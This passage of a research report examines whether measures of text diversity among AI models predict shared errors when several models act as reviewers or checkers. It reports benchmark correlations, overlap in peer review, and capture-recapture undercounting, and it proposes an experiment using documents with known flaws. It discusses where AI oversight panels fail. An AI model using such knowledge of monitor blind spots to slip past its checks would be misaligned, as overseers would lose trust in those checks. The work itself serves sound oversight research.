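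The compression-based measure did better. It measures how much space a file-compression program saves by compressing two responses together instead of separately. To remove the savings that length and the mix of characters would predict, the researchers repeat the calculation with the characters (strictly, bytes) in random order and subtract the result. What remains reflects patterns in how the text is put together. With MiniLM embedding distance also held fixed, the correlation was −0.216, and it was negative on all ten benchmarks. It shrank to −0.128 and −0.106 with the two stronger embedding models, and it also weakened with some other compression programs.

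Even a weak predictor can help when there are many panels to choose from. The researchers selected the 200 panels with the highest Vendi scores by the compression measure from 501,942 possible five-model panels. Under a majority vote, these panels gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for panels of similar accuracy. Choosing panels by embedding distance removed fewer errors.

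These results come from questions with short, fixed answers. No published study seems to have tested whether text diversity predicts which flaws reviewers miss in open-ended work.

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) provide indirect evidence in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*. They computed what amounts to an order-1 Vendi score from the reasoning of several small models that voted on answers. Their results for ARC, a set of science questions, show why the source of variety matters.

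| Agents | Vendi score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same prompt | 1.20 | 81.3% |
| Same model, different personas | 1.35 | 81.5% |
| Different models, same prompt | 1.25 | 83.8% |
| Different models and personas | 1.52 | 87.5% |

Giving one model several personas raised the Vendi score three times as much as mixing models did, but it barely improved accuracy. Mixing models improved accuracy more. Across all configurations, the score and accuracy tended to rise together, strongly on reasoning tasks and weakly on knowledge tasks. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their score measures differences in meaning, not in task-relevant information. They also measured accuracy rather than error correlation, so some of the gains could have causes other than a reduction in shared errors.

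Hossain and colleagues examined judges' errors directly and found that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate shared errors.

Measuring the diversity of agents' final answers comes closer to detecting shared errors than measuring the diversity of their text, but the score is the same whether the agents agree on a right answer or a wrong one. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports an experiment in which 30 agents running the same small Qwen model debated multiple-choice questions. The effective number of final answers was nearly the same on two benchmarks, 1.12 on one and 1.15 on a harder one, but the agents were unanimously wrong on 30% of questions in the first and 48% in the second.

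### Overlap in peer review

Scientific peer review, where several readers are supposed to notice different weaknesses, is the nearest real example of counting found problems as species. *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) compared the criticisms in reviews of the same paper. At ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, overlap between reviews rose from 12.0% in 2026 to 21.3% in 2027. A third review added 5.46 new problems, down from 6.12. In those two years, pairs of reviews that a detector flagged as AI-written overlapped by 4.5 percentage points more than unflagged pairs. This fits the claim in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) that AI reviewers lack human reviewers' range of perspectives.

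*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) matched AI criticisms with human ones on papers from Nature-family journals. One AI reviewer covered 26.9% of the points that human reviewers had raised, and three covered 46.3%. Three independent reviewers who each covered 26.9% would together cover about 61% on average (1 − 0.731³). Some of the shortfall is probably because some points are easy for any reviewer to notice.

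Neither study could count the flaws that everybody missed. Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate an animal population from two rounds of trapping. They multiply the two catches and divide by the number of animals caught both times. Suppose two reviewers each find 80 out of 100 flaws. If they are independent, they should have 64 in common, and the formula gives 80 × 80/64 = 100, which is correct. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, they should have 72 in common, and the formula gives about 89. Together they have found 88 flaws, so the estimate implies that about one remains, when 12 do. The method therefore undercounts when reviewers tend to miss the same flaws, which is the situation that matters for oversight. The only way to avoid this is to use work whose flaws are already known.

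### An experiment that could settle it

*FLAWS* (2025) inserts errors into scientific papers automatically, which provides the raw material for a direct test. The experiment could go as follows:

1. Collect several hundred papers and programs with known flaws. Some flaws should be natural ones that people discovered later, since inserted errors may be unusually easy or strange. Add documents without known flaws to measure false alarms.
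2. Have at least 30 models from many companies review every document several times, so that a model's random misses can be separated from its consistent ones.
3. Vary style independently of judgment. Rewrite each review in a different voice, and rewrite all the reviews in one common template, without changing which problems they report.
4. Have people who don't know which model wrote each review decide whether it identifies the flaw.
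5. For every pair of reviewers, calculate how often both miss a flaw, beyond what their error rates and the difficulty of the flaws would predict.
6. Compute each text measure on half of the documents and shared misses on the other half. Otherwise, two reviews could score as similar simply because both fail to mention the same flaw.

A good text measure should predict shared misses beyond what accuracy and company already predict, including for models left out of the analysis. It should hardly change when only the style changes. As a final, practical test, panels chosen with the measure should miss fewer flaws than randomly chosen panels with the same accuracy and false-alarm rate. Since each model appears in many pairs, uncertainty should be estimated by resampling models rather than pairs.

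A simple alternative to text measures is to test the reviewers directly on known flaws. If two reviewers each miss 10% of 200 flaws, they should miss about 2 of the same flaws if their misses are independent, and about 11 if their misses have a correlation of 0.5. A developer with a few hundred suitable test cases can thus detect a strong correlation without a text measure. Text measures would be most useful where such test cases are hard to produce, or for narrowing down a long list of models before testing them.

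### Choosing a measure

| Measure | Input | What it detects | What it misses | Use for oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cosine similarity or Rao's Q | Embeddings of responses | Repetitive or closely related text | Number of ideas; small changes that reverse a verdict | Weak clue to shared errors |
| Vendi score | Matrix of similarities between responses | Number of directions in which responses vary | Whether the variety concerns the task or only style | Screening candidates, if the similarity function has predicted errors before |
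| Hill partition of responses | Responses sorted into kinds | Variety within and between models | Whether answers are correct; anything the sorting rule ignores | Useful if the kinds are verdicts or reasons |
| Compression-based measure | Raw text of responses | Shared patterns in how text is put together | Meaning and correctness | Screening candidates; tested only on questions with fixed answers |
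| Effective semantic diversity | Outputs with a check of quality and behavior | Distinct outputs that work | Whether different outputs fail independently | Comparing the real flaws that reviewers find |
| Hill partition of missed items | Known flaws and each reviewer's misses | How far the sets of misses overlap | Effect of the error rate, unless corrected; flaws missed by a whole panel | Describing which reviewers miss different flaws |
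| Error correlation or CAPA | Verdicts or answers with an answer key | Agreement on errors beyond chance | Causes of the errors; failures of three or more checkers together | Choosing a second checker |
| Share of flaws that every checker misses | Known flaws and each reviewer's misses | Failures that no alarm would catch | Why they happen; false alarms | Estimating what gets past a panel when one alarm is enough |
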